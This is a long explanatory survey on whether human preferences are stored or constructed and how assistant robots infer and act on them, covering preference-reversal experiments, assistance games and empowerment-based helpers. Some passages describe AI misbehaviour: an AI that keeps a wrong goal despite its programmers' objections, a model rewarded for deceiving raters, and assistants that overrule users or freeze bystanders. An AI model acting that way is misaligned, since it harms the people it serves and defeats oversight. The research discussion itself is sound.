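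Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the bet's other features. On average, the students priced the long shots $3.56 above the bets' average result and the safer bets 7 cents below it. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the other features count for more. In a second experiment, students picked the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss and 34% of the time when it carried the smaller one. The difference in losses had no such effect on their prices.

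In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. The selling procedure also gave them a reason to state their true prices. The experimenter made a random offer for each bet and bought the bet for that amount if the student's price was no higher, so overstating a price could only lose the student a worthwhile sale. Even so, when students chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time.

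Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who had chosen the safer bet over the long shot all three times. He had priced the safer bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550. Lichtenstein showed him how she could exploit this. She would sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet, which he preferred, and buy that back for 401. He would have no bet and 149 fewer points, and she could start again. The student laughed and said that he might change something, but he rejected the possible changes they went through. He didn't think the long shot was worth as little as 399 points, and he wouldn't be happier playing it than the safer bet.

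A robot that asked this student to choose between the bets would record that he prefers the safer one, but a robot that asked him to price each bet would record the opposite. Repeating either question would make the robot more confident in the answer it had recorded. Participants in Park's study mostly gave the same answers two weeks later, which shows that the same question tends to produce the same answer. It doesn't show that a different question about the same thing would get a consistent answer.

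A defender of stored preferences could say that the student really prefers the safer bet and that pricing is the faulty method, because the large prize distorts his prices. This may be right, since the prices for long shots do look far too high. But the student stood by his price after hearing the case for changing it, so the claim that his choice shows his real preference needs support other than his own opinion.

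### Which question comes first

*Aspects of Endowment* (Johnson, Häubl and Keinan, 2007) offers an account of how people arrive at a value, starting from a well-known puzzle. Researchers give some people a coffee mug and ask what they would sell it for. They offer other people a choice between the same mug and various amounts of cash. Both groups will leave with either a mug or some money, but the sellers typically demand at least twice as much as it takes to make the choosers prefer cash. The usual explanation is that people dislike losing a mug more than they like gaining one.

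According to Johnson and colleagues' query theory, people value the mug by asking themselves a series of questions. Sellers first ask why they should keep the mug and then why they should take the money, while choosers start with the money. Recalling reasons for one option makes it harder to recall reasons for the other, so each group comes up with more reasons for the option it considered first.

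The researchers had people list their thoughts as they decided. Sellers and choosers listed different things, and the lists predicted how much they valued the mug. The researchers then told people which reasons to list first, and the gap in value disappeared when sellers and choosers used each other's natural order. The order alone could also produce a similar gap between people who didn't own a mug.

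Choices about waiting follow the same pattern. People are more impatient when asked to put off a benefit than when offered the chance to bring it forward. In *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (Weber, Johnson and colleagues, 2007), participants listed reasons for having something now and reasons for having it later. The difference appeared when they listed the reasons in the order that came naturally in each situation, and disappeared when they reversed that order.

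Suppose the woman at the desk could think of three reasons to have tea and three reasons not to, but always recalls all three on the side she considers first and only one on the other. If the robot asks "Would you like some tea?", she first thinks of reasons to have it, recalls three for and one against, and says yes. If it asks "Are you all right without tea?", she first thinks of reasons not to have it, recalls three against and one for, and says yes, which now means she doesn't want tea. The two answers conflict, but both are sincere and neither is a correction of the other.

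The order matters only when the reasons for and against are fairly balanced, so it wouldn't lead someone who hates tea to ask for a cup. Under query theory, people still hold plenty in memory. The woman remembers that tea warms her hands and keeps her awake, even if she hasn't stored a decision about whether to have some now. A note of her reasons might therefore stay accurate longer than a note of her answer.

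### Tea, going home or cocaine

The other options on offer can also change what a reasonable person picks. In an example from Sen (1993), *Internal Consistency of Choice*, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she would rather accept than go home. If he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she goes home. With *C* for her choice from a list,

*C*{tea, leave} = tea

*C*{tea, leave, cocaine} = leave.

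This breaks a basic rule of consistent choice, which is that someone who picks an option from a long list should also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. But her behaviour isn't odd, because she learns something about her host from the offer of cocaine.

In another of Sen's examples, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket because taking it would be rude, but takes one if there are two. The guest learns nothing new about the first apple from seeing the second. Similarly, if the robot brings the woman a plate with one biscuit while a colleague is watching, and she declines, she may still want the biscuit. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem similarly shows that behaviour alone doesn't identify a person's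 rewards.

Who does the choosing can also matter. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) describes a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair, but who won't hurry to take it herself. Watching her choose a plain chair would mislead a robot about which chair to bring her. Sen adds that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. A donkey that can't rank two haystacks should still eat from one before it starves, and its choice wouldn't show that it ranked that haystack higher.

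The usual reply to Sen's examples is to describe the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different options, and the guest can have a stable preference about each. This seems right, and it makes the examples less damaging to the idea of stored preferences than the bets are. But if every change in the menu created new options, no choice could ever conflict with another, and no record would help with a menu the robot hadn't seen. So somebody has to decide which differences count. A designer who knows table manners can decide this for apples, but couldn't work it out from a list of what people took.

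### Tastes that people have to find out

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott responded to findings like the preference reversals with what he called the discovered preference hypothesis. He proposed that people have coherent preferences but come to understand them through reflection and practice. They make mistakes in unfamiliar tasks, but these should fade if they have enough experience and something at stake. On this view, the students' reversals were beginners' mistakes, because hardly anyone has practised selling tickets to bets.

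*Preference discovery* (2025) reports an online experiment on how people might learn their own preferences. Participants chose among fictitious goods over a limited number of rounds. The researchers had set each good's value, and participants started with only rough guesses. They eventually learned most of the values, but not all. They reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds, and they tried new goods less and less over time.

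They also ended up too pessimistic about the goods whose value they hadn't learned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman knows sencha is worth 5 to her and has never tried oolong. If she expects oolong to be worth 7 but it is worth 3, she will try it and find out. If she expects 3 but it is worth 7, she will keep drinking sencha and won't discover her error. So when a robot sees her choose sencha every day, her habit may rest on underestimating oolong.

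The experiment can't show that people have fixed tastes to discover, because the researchers supplied the tastes. A more relevant test is whether preference reversals disappear in experienced people. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, by Lichtenstein and Slovic, found that they persisted among people gambling in Las Vegas, with losing bets as well as winning ones. Plott's supporters can answer that a casino gives people a lot of practice choosing bets and almost none pricing them. That is fair, but it narrows the hypothesis, because knowing one's preference in one kind of task would then not help in another.

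Even when practice makes people consistent, they may not have discovered a preference they already had. Traders in a repeated market can settle on similar prices by copying the going rate, and the woman may drink sencha at three because she did so yesterday.

### Which wants are likely to last?

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017), in *Preference Discovery*, worked out a theory of choice for people who learn their tastes through experience. The tastes most likely to stay undiscovered are those for things a person rarely comes across or expects to dislike. Together with the experiments on bets and mugs, this gives a rough way to sort the woman's wants:

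| What the robot might record | Her experience | How well the record should last |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers sencha to Assam | Hundreds of cups of each, and she tastes the result at once | Well, while her health and routine stay the same |
| Doesn't want oolong | None | Badly, because she is unlikely to correct the guess by herself |
| Would pay $60 for a better kettle | She has bought two kettles in her life | Badly as a number, though she may well want the kettle |
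| Doesn't want the last biscuit | Plenty, but in different company | Only for similar company |
| Would refuse a certain treatment if she became ill | None, until she is ill | Badly, so somebody should ask again nearer the time |

Nobody has tested this table as a whole, but it fits the finding from the digital twins that a person's earlier answer to a question was the best predictor of her later answer to it.

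A preference can last without being stored. If the woman constructs a new preference for sencha every afternoon from the same memories and in the same circumstances, she will keep choosing it, and a robot that looks up yesterday's answer will bring the right tea. A constructed preference behaves differently from a stored one only when the circumstances change. The stored preference would stay the same until she revised it, while the constructed one could change as soon as her doctor mentions her heart or the robot rewords its question.

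### The man who says he wants money

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, have drawn various conclusions from this. Armstrong's conclusion is about methods such as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine work together to maximise the person's reward function. These methods assume that the person knows the function and the machine has to learn it.

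Armstrong imagines an AI that asks a man what he really wants. He says money, and when the AI asks whether he is sure, he says yes. If the AI assumes that he knows the answer, it then tries to make him as much money as possible. Armstrong thinks it should instead assume that the man has a collection of partial preferences, each of which makes sense in the situations he is used to. It would then ask about situations where money doesn't bring the things he associates with it. For example, would he still want to be rich if he couldn't buy anything and everyone despised him? The man probably has no answer ready, and the AI helps him form one.

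Under the same approach, if someone wants to date a particular person because she thinks it would make her happy and respected, Armstrong's AI would treat happiness and respect as the preferences. If she were wrong about what the relationship would bring, the AI would steer her away from it, which goes much further than telling Fred which box holds the diamond.

One objection is that an AI could believe in a fixed answer and still ask the extra questions, as long as it knew that people speak loosely and that "money" is often a poor description of what they want. Armstrong's fairly modest claim is that assuming a known answer is harmless in many circumstances and disastrous only at the extreme. But the two assumptions lead to different behavior when the man's answers conflict. An AI that believed in a fixed answer would treat some of his replies as errors and keep asking until the errors averaged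 out. An AI that helped him form an answer could point out the conflict and let him settle it.

Query theory raises another problem for the proposal. If the AI asks about being despised before it asks about being poor, it may help the man form a different preference than if it asked in the opposite order. Armstrong's method averages over several ways of asking, which would reduce the effect of any single wording, but it is hard to say why the average should be what the man wants. He might reasonably prefer to see how his answers varied and decide for himself.

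A commenter on Armstrong's plan described a preference that asking more questions may not settle. The commenter values positive conscious experiences but can't tell which physical systems have them, so doesn't know how to extend this preference to every possible world. The commenter doubted that standard machine learning could extend it either. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, and described the problem as working out what the words refer to.

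### A preference in the machine's model

Another commenter drew a more radical conclusion from the same plan, that people have preferences only within a particular model of them. On this view, people are clusters of atoms, and describing them as having preferences leaves out nearly all the detail about the atoms. The preferences an AI works out exist in its own model, and there are no further "actual preferences" inside the person to check them against. The commenter said the task was always to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong suggested a milder version, in which people lack *consistent* preferences and the AI looks for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties.

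The argument from atoms would also rule out facts about temperature. The temperature of a cup of tea appears only in a description that leaves out the individual molecules, but a robot that mistakes boiling tea for lukewarm tea is still wrong. Preferences could be facts about a person in the same way. The bets give the commenter a better argument. Good thermometers give the same reading for a cup of tea, while choosing between the two bets and pricing them gave opposite results, so it is less clear that both methods were measuring the same thing.

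The commenter's own formula also depends on at least one preference that exists outside the model. If people want to be modelled in a certain way, that is a fact about them that the AI can get wrong. Without such a fact, the AI may as well use whichever model is easiest to satisfy, such as one in which the woman at the desk never wants anything.

### What a ranking leaves out

Economists typically model preferences as a function that takes in the state of the person and the world and outputs a decision. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) objects that this treats preferences as units with no internal structure. Economists can predict a lot without knowing why people prefer what they do, but Sotala thinks that an AI meant to act on people's values needs to know the reasons.

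One of his examples is a drug addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Another is a test in which young children point to one of two trays of treats, knowing that they will get the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and so get the tray with two. An observer who went by their decisions would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

Reasons matter even more when the world changes. American law once held that landowners controlled everything above their land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed right because landowners lost very little and it made air travel possible. A machine that had stored only the rule that ownership extends upwards for ever would have had no way to work out that the change was right.

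Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which people have previously received rewards. The pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept would then encode, at least partly, how much good the brain expects from such situations. This feeling rightly varies with the state of the body. Rats, for example, normally dislike very salty tastes but come to want and like them when they are short of salt. On this account, "likes tea" would be shorthand for a feeling that varies with the woman's thirst, the weather and how much tea she has already drunk.

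Sotala concentrates on what people like and sets aside what they want without liking, because wanting without liking seems closer to compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, and it doesn't easily account for things people value for reasons other than how they feel, such as fair treatment for tea pickers they will never meet. Some of his examples also count against simple rankings more than against preferences in general. For instance, Armstrong's meta-preferences can represent an addict who wishes he didn't want the drug.

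### Copying the judge instead of the verdicts

If the reasons matter more than the verdict, a robot might try to copy how a person judges. A commenter suggested this when Armstrong was defending a version of his partial preferences, in which a person pictures a situation and labels some outcomes as better than others. The commenter pointed out that these labels fit the person's situation, while the machine will be in a different one, with different information. The commenter thought it would be better to copy the procedure the person uses to build and label these pictures, which the machine could then apply to its own situation.

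With a good copy of how the woman judges things, rather than just a stored note about strong coffee, the robot would take into account that her doctor is worried about her heart and might infer that she would now prefer something else.

The same commenter listed serious problems. A machine that copied someone's picture of the world would copy her mistakes too, and might do little better than if she steered it by remote control. If it searched through far more options than she would, it would keep finding strange cases in which her judgement gives bad answers. Her judgement also works together with her senses, reflexes, tools and friends, which the machine would replace with others. People also have mental models of each other, so the machine would have to distinguish what she likes from what she thinks her colleague likes. The commenter expected most neuroscientists to say that they couldn't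 extract such a procedure from a brain now or in ten years, but was still more optimistic about this approach than about any other.

Armstrong replied with the example of someone thinking, "If someone is drowning, I should help them". The machine doesn't have to take the thinker's point of view, because the thought breaks down into "they should be helped" and "I should get the credit for helping". The machine can try to help the thinker carry out the rescue, and do it itself if that fails. The words are clear enough in typical cases like this one, and Armstrong would have the preference weaken as cases become less typical. He conceded that using neuroscience to read such thoughts was still mostly science fiction.

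Neither of them discussed what to do if the procedure's answer depends on where it starts, as people's valuations of mugs did. A perfect copy of the woman would say yes to both of the robot's questions about tea. The designer would have to choose a starting point for the copy, and the procedure doesn't specify one. Language models that answer as a particular person are already a crude attempt at such copying, and the digital twins captured very little that was specific to the person.

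### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target. They reject three assumptions they find throughout the field: that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that an AI system should therefore match the preferences of one or more people. A preference ranking leaves out why one option is better, for example because it is kinder or fairer. Some values may not be comparable, in which case they can't be ranked on a single scale. And a theory that people should satisfy their preferences doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

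They would have an AI system meet standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people it affects would negotiate and agree on these standards. For an office robot, they might agree that it should offer drinks before making them, bring adults what they ask for, and keep each person's health information private. These standards would apply whether the woman's taste in tea is stored or constructed. A trading assistant with decent standards wouldn't repeatedly take 149 points from the student, whichever bet he really preferred.

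One objection is that people need preferences to negotiate with. Someone choosing between two codes of conduct for robots is in an unfamiliar situation and won't see the results for a long time, so her opinion will probably be less settled than her opinion of sencha. Defenders of the proposal can reply that unsettled opinions are less of a problem for a standard than for a record of what people already want. People form the standard by hearing each other's reasons and can change it later the same way, and nobody claims it was in their heads beforehand.

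This reply is fairly convincing for rules that a whole office has to share. But the robot still needs to learn about individuals, because a standard like "bring people drinks they like" doesn't specify whether this woman takes milk.

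## How should a robot turn an uncertain guess into action?

Suppose the robot knows that this woman takes milk and, having seen her lift the empty cup, estimates a 0.86 probability that she wants tea. To act on that estimate, it also needs a reason to help her and a way to decide whether 0.86 is high enough to justify boiling the kettle.

### Knowing what she wants without aiming at it

In the early 2010s, writers on AI safety argued that a machine clever enough to understand what people want would not necessarily aim to do it. They were answering the argument that a machine that can't understand "make people happy" is too stupid to be dangerous, and that one that can need only be told to do what we mean. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum discussion, describes Yudkowsky's version of the objection. In it, a superintelligent AI with the goal "make humans happy"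 puts everybody on a dopamine drip. It listens to their protests and understands that its programmers now think the goal was a mistake, but it carries on because nobody programmed it to do what its programmers want.

Programmers could not simply give an AI the goal of doing what they meant, because they would have to write this goal while the machine was still too simple to understand the phrase. They would have to define "what we meant" in code. If they got the definition slightly wrong, the machine might later become clever enough to see the error, but it would have no reason to correct it.

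A common reply is that this assumes a goal written by hand, before the machine understands anything. Today's language models first learn from text what people usually mean, and developers then train them to act on it. This is a good reply to the claim that a machine must end up indifferent to what people meant, but it doesn't show that the training produces the right aim. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that the people who rate a model's answers can be fooled into approving unhelpful ones, which rewards the model for deceiving them. The usual training also favours a single impressive answer, so it discourages the model from asking what the user wants.

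### A reward that only one player knows

Laidlaw and colleagues prefer to build the motive into the problem, using an assistance game. They credit the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014) and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot act in the same surroundings and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Both try to maximise

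*J* = expected value of Σ γ^(*t*−1) *R*(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *r*ₜ; θ),

where *s*ₜ is the state at time *t*, *h*ₜ is the person's action, *r*ₜ is the robot's action and θ stands for what the person wants. The factor γ again makes later rewards count for less.

In this game, the robot's score depends on θ, so whatever it learns about θ, such as that she wants tea, can change its best action. This also gives it a reason to watch her, ask her questions and accept corrections. Sharing the whole reward matters because an assistant rewarded only for its own actions might gain by stopping the person from acting, so that it could do the work itself. Laidlaw and colleagues gave this warning when they tried such a reward.

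### Fetch, ask or wait

To apply this to the desk, we need some values. Say that tea is worth 2 to her if she wants it and costs her 4 if she doesn't, because it breaks her concentration and she has to deal with the cup. Answering a question costs her 0.5, and for now she always answers truthfully. If *p* is the probability that she wants tea, the robot's three options are worth

fetch: 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 4

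ask: 2*p* − 0.5

wait: 0.

Asking avoids the loss of 4, because the robot fetches tea only if she says yes, but she pays for the question either way.

| Probability that she wants tea | Fetch | Ask | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −3.40 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.86 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.70 | 1.40 | 0 |

Asking is better than waiting when *p* is above 0.25, and better than fetching when *p* is below 0.875. At 0.86 the robot should therefore ask, though asking is only slightly better than fetching. If the question made her worse off by 0.6, the robot should fetch the tea instead.

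People don't always answer accurately. Suppose her answer matches what she wants nine times out of ten, because she sometimes says yes to be polite or no without looking up. At 0.86, asking is now worth 0.99, less than fetching. The range in which asking is best shrinks to between about 0.41 and 0.82. Above that range the robot should fetch without asking, and below it the robot should leave her alone. Asking would be best at 0.86 only if her answers were right more than 97% of the time.

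Overconfidence can do more damage. With a different assumption about how carefully she chooses her actions, the robot got 0.98 from the same reach, which is high enough for it to fetch the tea without asking. If the right figure is 0.86, this loses her only 0.06 on average. But if she fidgets and the right figure is 0.6, fetching is worth −0.4 and asking is worth 0.7. The robot still expects 1.88 from fetching, so it doesn't ask the question that would have corrected it.

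Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his collaborators used similar reasoning to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. In their example, which Quanta Magazine described in 2020, a robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book Harriet an expensive hotel room. It estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, and +10 on average. If every value in that range is equally likely, letting her decide is worth +18 on average, because she will cancel the booking whenever its value is below zero. Russell's group proved that Robbie will generally let Harriet decide unless it is completely certain what she would choose.

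This result is less reassuring if asking Harriet has a downside. At 0.9, the robot at the desk is still uncertain, but it fetches the tea without asking. The result also depends on Harriet being a good judge of hotel rooms. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies an assistance game in which people differ in both their tastes and how well they choose, and the person needs the assistant because she can't find the better options by herself. If Harriet might cancel a room she would have loved, letting her decide is worth less than 18.

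### Choosing which questions to ask

A designer can write down three options for tea, but most requests could mean too many things to list. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a program that makes the same comparison in ordinary language. A language model generates several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. For each possible question, the program simulates the user's answer, updates the scores and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if this improvement outweighs the penalty for asking.

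This differs from asking the question that would most reduce the robot's uncertainty. The robot may be very unsure whether she prefers the red cup or the blue one, but the answer is useless if only the red one is clean. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, two methods based on uncertainty alone gave answers about as good as REVOIR's, but with one language model they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

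Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR in a simulated kitchen, on tasks such as preparing an omelette for someone with unstated preferences, like using non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%. A robot that always asked also satisfied only about half, and it asked about eleven times as many questions.

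Language models played all the users, and the researchers set the penalty for each question at 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. A real cook would probably set a higher one. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, and in the kitchen it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking.

### When she can correct the robot

Sometimes the easiest way to find out what someone wants is to start and see whether she objects. Suppose the woman can stop the robot with a word as it heads for the kettle, so that a wrong guess loses her 1 instead of 4. Fetching is then worth 3*p* − 1, which at 0.86 comes to 1.58, compared with 1.22 for asking. The robot should now ask only when the probability is between 0.25 and 0.5.

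REVOIR made this adjustment by itself, asking fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer. The total number of questions and corrections also fell, while both numbers rose with the other methods in that comparison. General reasoning models did badly at this kind of judgement. One asked very few clarifying questions when its reasoning effort was set above low, apparently because it used the effort to compose its answer.

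A correction works only if the robot interprets it correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that its partner can't correct in one move. She and the robot are building one of two shapes, starting from two stacked blocks. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. She wants shape A, so she puts a block at the side, which also fits shape B.

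The robot uses ordinary inverse planning. Someone building A would certainly make this move, and someone building B would make it half the time. If *b* is the robot's prior for A, its posterior is

*b* / (*b* + ½(1 − *b*)) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*).

With a prior of 0.2 for A, the posterior is 0.33, so the robot still chooses B and puts the last block on top. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would have added one at the side and finished B that way. Whenever the prior for A is below a third, she can't prevent B, even if the robot assumes that she is perfectly rational.

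To fix this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that she chooses her moves knowing how it will interpret them. If she wanted B, she would put her block on top, because only B needs one there, so a block at the side means she wants A. The more rational the robot takes her to be, the closer its probability for A gets to 1, however unlikely A seemed beforehand. They prove that one round of this reasoning finds the best joint strategy in games where each goal has its own signal and sending it doesn't lower the person's reward. They checked this by calculation on the two shapes, with no human partners.

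They argue that this makes a robot more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate. That may be true when somebody is trying to correct the robot. But the woman at the desk lifted her cup without looking away from the screen, and a robot that read this as a message would become overconfident in a new way. It would be safer to treat her movement as a message only when she turns to the robot and pushes the cup towards it.

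### Building a house with an unknown plan

Laidlaw and colleagues tried an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, each a plan for a house. A player builds the house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

A standard reinforcement learning program learned to do almost nothing, because most of the block changes it made early in training were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. During training, AssistanceZero uses these predictions to search ahead for useful actions.

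With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the player's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3% and cut them to 241. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and after the player broke one extra block, it removed the others.

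This is the best evidence here that an assistance game can produce a robot people find useful, because real people took part and the assistant had never seen their houses. But each player built the same house several times from a definite plan. A robot would have no such plan to discover if it were helping a woman who decides whether she wants tea only when somebody offers it.

### When the robot thinks she is wrong

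A robot may be uncertain about whether a person should have what she wants, as well as about what she wants. *ProAct* calls for robots to be more independent, but only modestly so. In its main example, someone is taking a full bag out of a bin. A robot that predicts her next step and carries it out will try to tie the bag while she is tying it, and get in her way. ProAct's program has a graph of which steps depend on which others, so it can fetch a new bag in the meantime. It chose such parallel steps more often than leading commercial models did.

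This robot does something other than her next step, but it shares her goal, and few people would object. The benchmark also includes safety monitoring, where a system should step in against risky behaviour and so may work against what the person is trying to do.

The woman's fourth coffee at nine in the evening falls between these cases. Suppose the coffee is worth 2 if it is good for her by her own standards, and −3 if it isn't. Before she asks, the robot thinks there is a 0.1 probability that it is good for her. If she chooses well, she might ask for such a coffee 95% of the time when it is good for her and 5% of the time when it isn't. Her request then raises the probability to 0.68, and bringing the coffee has an expected value of 0.4. But if the robot thinks she would ask 80% of the time even when the coffee is bad for her, her request raises the probability only to 0.12, and bringing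 it has an expected value of −2.4.

The two robots agree about caffeine and sleep but disagree about how good her judgement is. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't settle that question. A robot in an assistance game can therefore be paternalistic, overruling her even while it tries to maximise her reward.

One reason to let her decide is that machines have been poor at predicting what particular people want, and she knows things about her evening that the robot doesn't, such as whether she has to finish something by morning. Many people also mind being overruled, even by someone who turns out to be right, and a calculation that counts only coffee and sleep leaves this out. Even helpers who know the answer to a problem have to choose whether to step in. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), participants had the solution to a brain teaser, watched a student reason towards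 it step by step, and could interrupt at any point with a message. A hint would get the student to the solution sooner, but the student may have wanted to find it alone.

A robot that tells her about the caffeine once and then brings the coffee is in effect keeping a minimum level of trust in her judgement. That seems right for adults whose choices mainly affect themselves. The minimum makes less sense if she is delirious, since her request would then be weak evidence of what is good for her, or if she is about to drink from a bottle of cleaning fluid and there is no time to explain.

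### Helping without guessing the goal

Some researchers avoid the question of what she wants. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, which is how much her actions influence what happens later. They measure it as the mutual information between her action *a* and a future state *s*⁺, given the present state *s*:

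*I* = average of log [ *P*(*s*⁺ | *s*, *a*) / *P*(*s*⁺ | *s*) ].

Suppose a person is equally likely to turn left or right in a corridor, and each way leads to a different room. Before she turns, the probability that she ends up in either room is 0.5. Afterwards, it is 1 for the room she turned towards. With logarithms to base 2, her influence is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If boxes block the way to one room, so that she ends up in the other whichever way she turns, her influence is 0. A robot can restore the bit by moving the boxes, without knowing which room she prefers.

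In larger settings, nobody can list all the possible futures. Myers and colleagues therefore train one network to predict the future from the situation and the actions of both the person and the assistant, and another to predict it without the person's action. The difference between the predictions shows how much the person's action mattered, and the assistant learns to make this difference large, now and later.

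Under certain assumptions, greater empowerment provably guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward people get. One assumption is that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states. This describes an office poorly, because many people there want the same things, such as tea, and many possible states are ones nobody wants.

They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated human trained to imitate real players. These are the average scores:

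| Kitchen layout | Empowerment (new method) | Inferring the reward | Empowerment (older method) | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new empowerment method did best in every kitchen. However, the assistant that inferred the reward did only slightly better than random actions in the first kitchen, about as well as them in the second and much worse in the third, so the table compares empowerment with a weak version of goal inference. Myers and colleagues didn't test their assistant with real people, and it must be able to observe the person's actions.

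People don't always want more options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has far fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options would try to stop them. Similarly, a robot might keep the last bag of sencha from the woman because saving it leaves her more choices later. Like the random rewards that led Tong's robot to free the child from the vat, empowerment is better suited to removing obstacles than to satisfying tastes.

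The two approaches can work together, though. The robot could put a flask of tea within her reach and leave. Say this is worth 1.8 if she wants tea, since she has to pour it herself, and -0.3 if she doesn't. If the probability that she wants tea is 0.86, the flask has an expected value of 1.51, which is higher than that of fetching a cup or asking.

Widening one person's options can narrow another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to meet. They studied this on small grids where an assistant helped a user while a bystander pursued goals of their own. The table shows how often the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 randomly generated layouts:

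| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some of these assistants blocked the bystander's way. Others did harm by doing nothing. For example, when a bystander started out trapped in a corner, the assistant left the box in place because the user never needed to go there. The worst results came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant that maximised empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing anyone.

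Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the user-only version had reduced the bystander's influence, the new version increased it in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. A designer could weight the two people differently, much as Empathic DQN weights the robot against the cat, but Yang and colleagues found no correct answer about whom to put first.

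## What changes once the robot acts on its model of the person?

Suppose a robot records the woman at the desk for a month before acting. She takes a cup from the shelf at about three most afternoons, so one day the robot puts the cup on her desk at ten to three. She reaches for the shelf out of habit, finds no cup and goes looking for it. The robot's earlier recordings contain nothing like this, because only she moved cups that month. The robot then adds her search to its recordings, and may wrongly infer that she likes to walk round the office at three.

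### Comparing the day with one that didn't happen

In unprompted assistance, the level that Patel and Chernova study, the robot can use only the current state of the room and ξ, the record of everything the person and the robot have done so far. The robot's past actions have altered both.

Their measure of help, which compares ξ with ξ′, the course of events without a robot, has two parts. *V* is the total value of the goals she completes, and *C* is the total cost of everybody's actions:

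Δ*V* = *V*(ξ) − *V*(ξ′)

Δ*C* = *C*(ξ) − *C*(ξ′).

The robot's contribution is Δ*V* − Δ*C*. A welcome cup of tea raises *V* if she would have gone without one. If she would have made it herself, *V* stays the same but *C* falls, and the robot can also free her to do something else she values. A wrong guess raises *C*, because she has to put things back or look for them.

### Two simulated people

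Earlier researchers mostly tested such robots offline, by replaying a recording of someone's day and checking whether each of the robot's actions matched what the person did next. A recorded person can't respond to the robot, for example by looking for a cup it has moved. Patel and Chernova therefore built a closed-loop evaluation, in which a simulated person reacts to the robot.

The experiments used HOMER+, a dataset of daily routines in three simulated households over several weeks, based on patterns that crowdworkers supplied. The robot could only move objects, such as a bowl from the cupboard to the table. One simulated user was scripted to skip any move the robot had already made, fetch objects from wherever the robot had left them, and otherwise follow the recorded routine.

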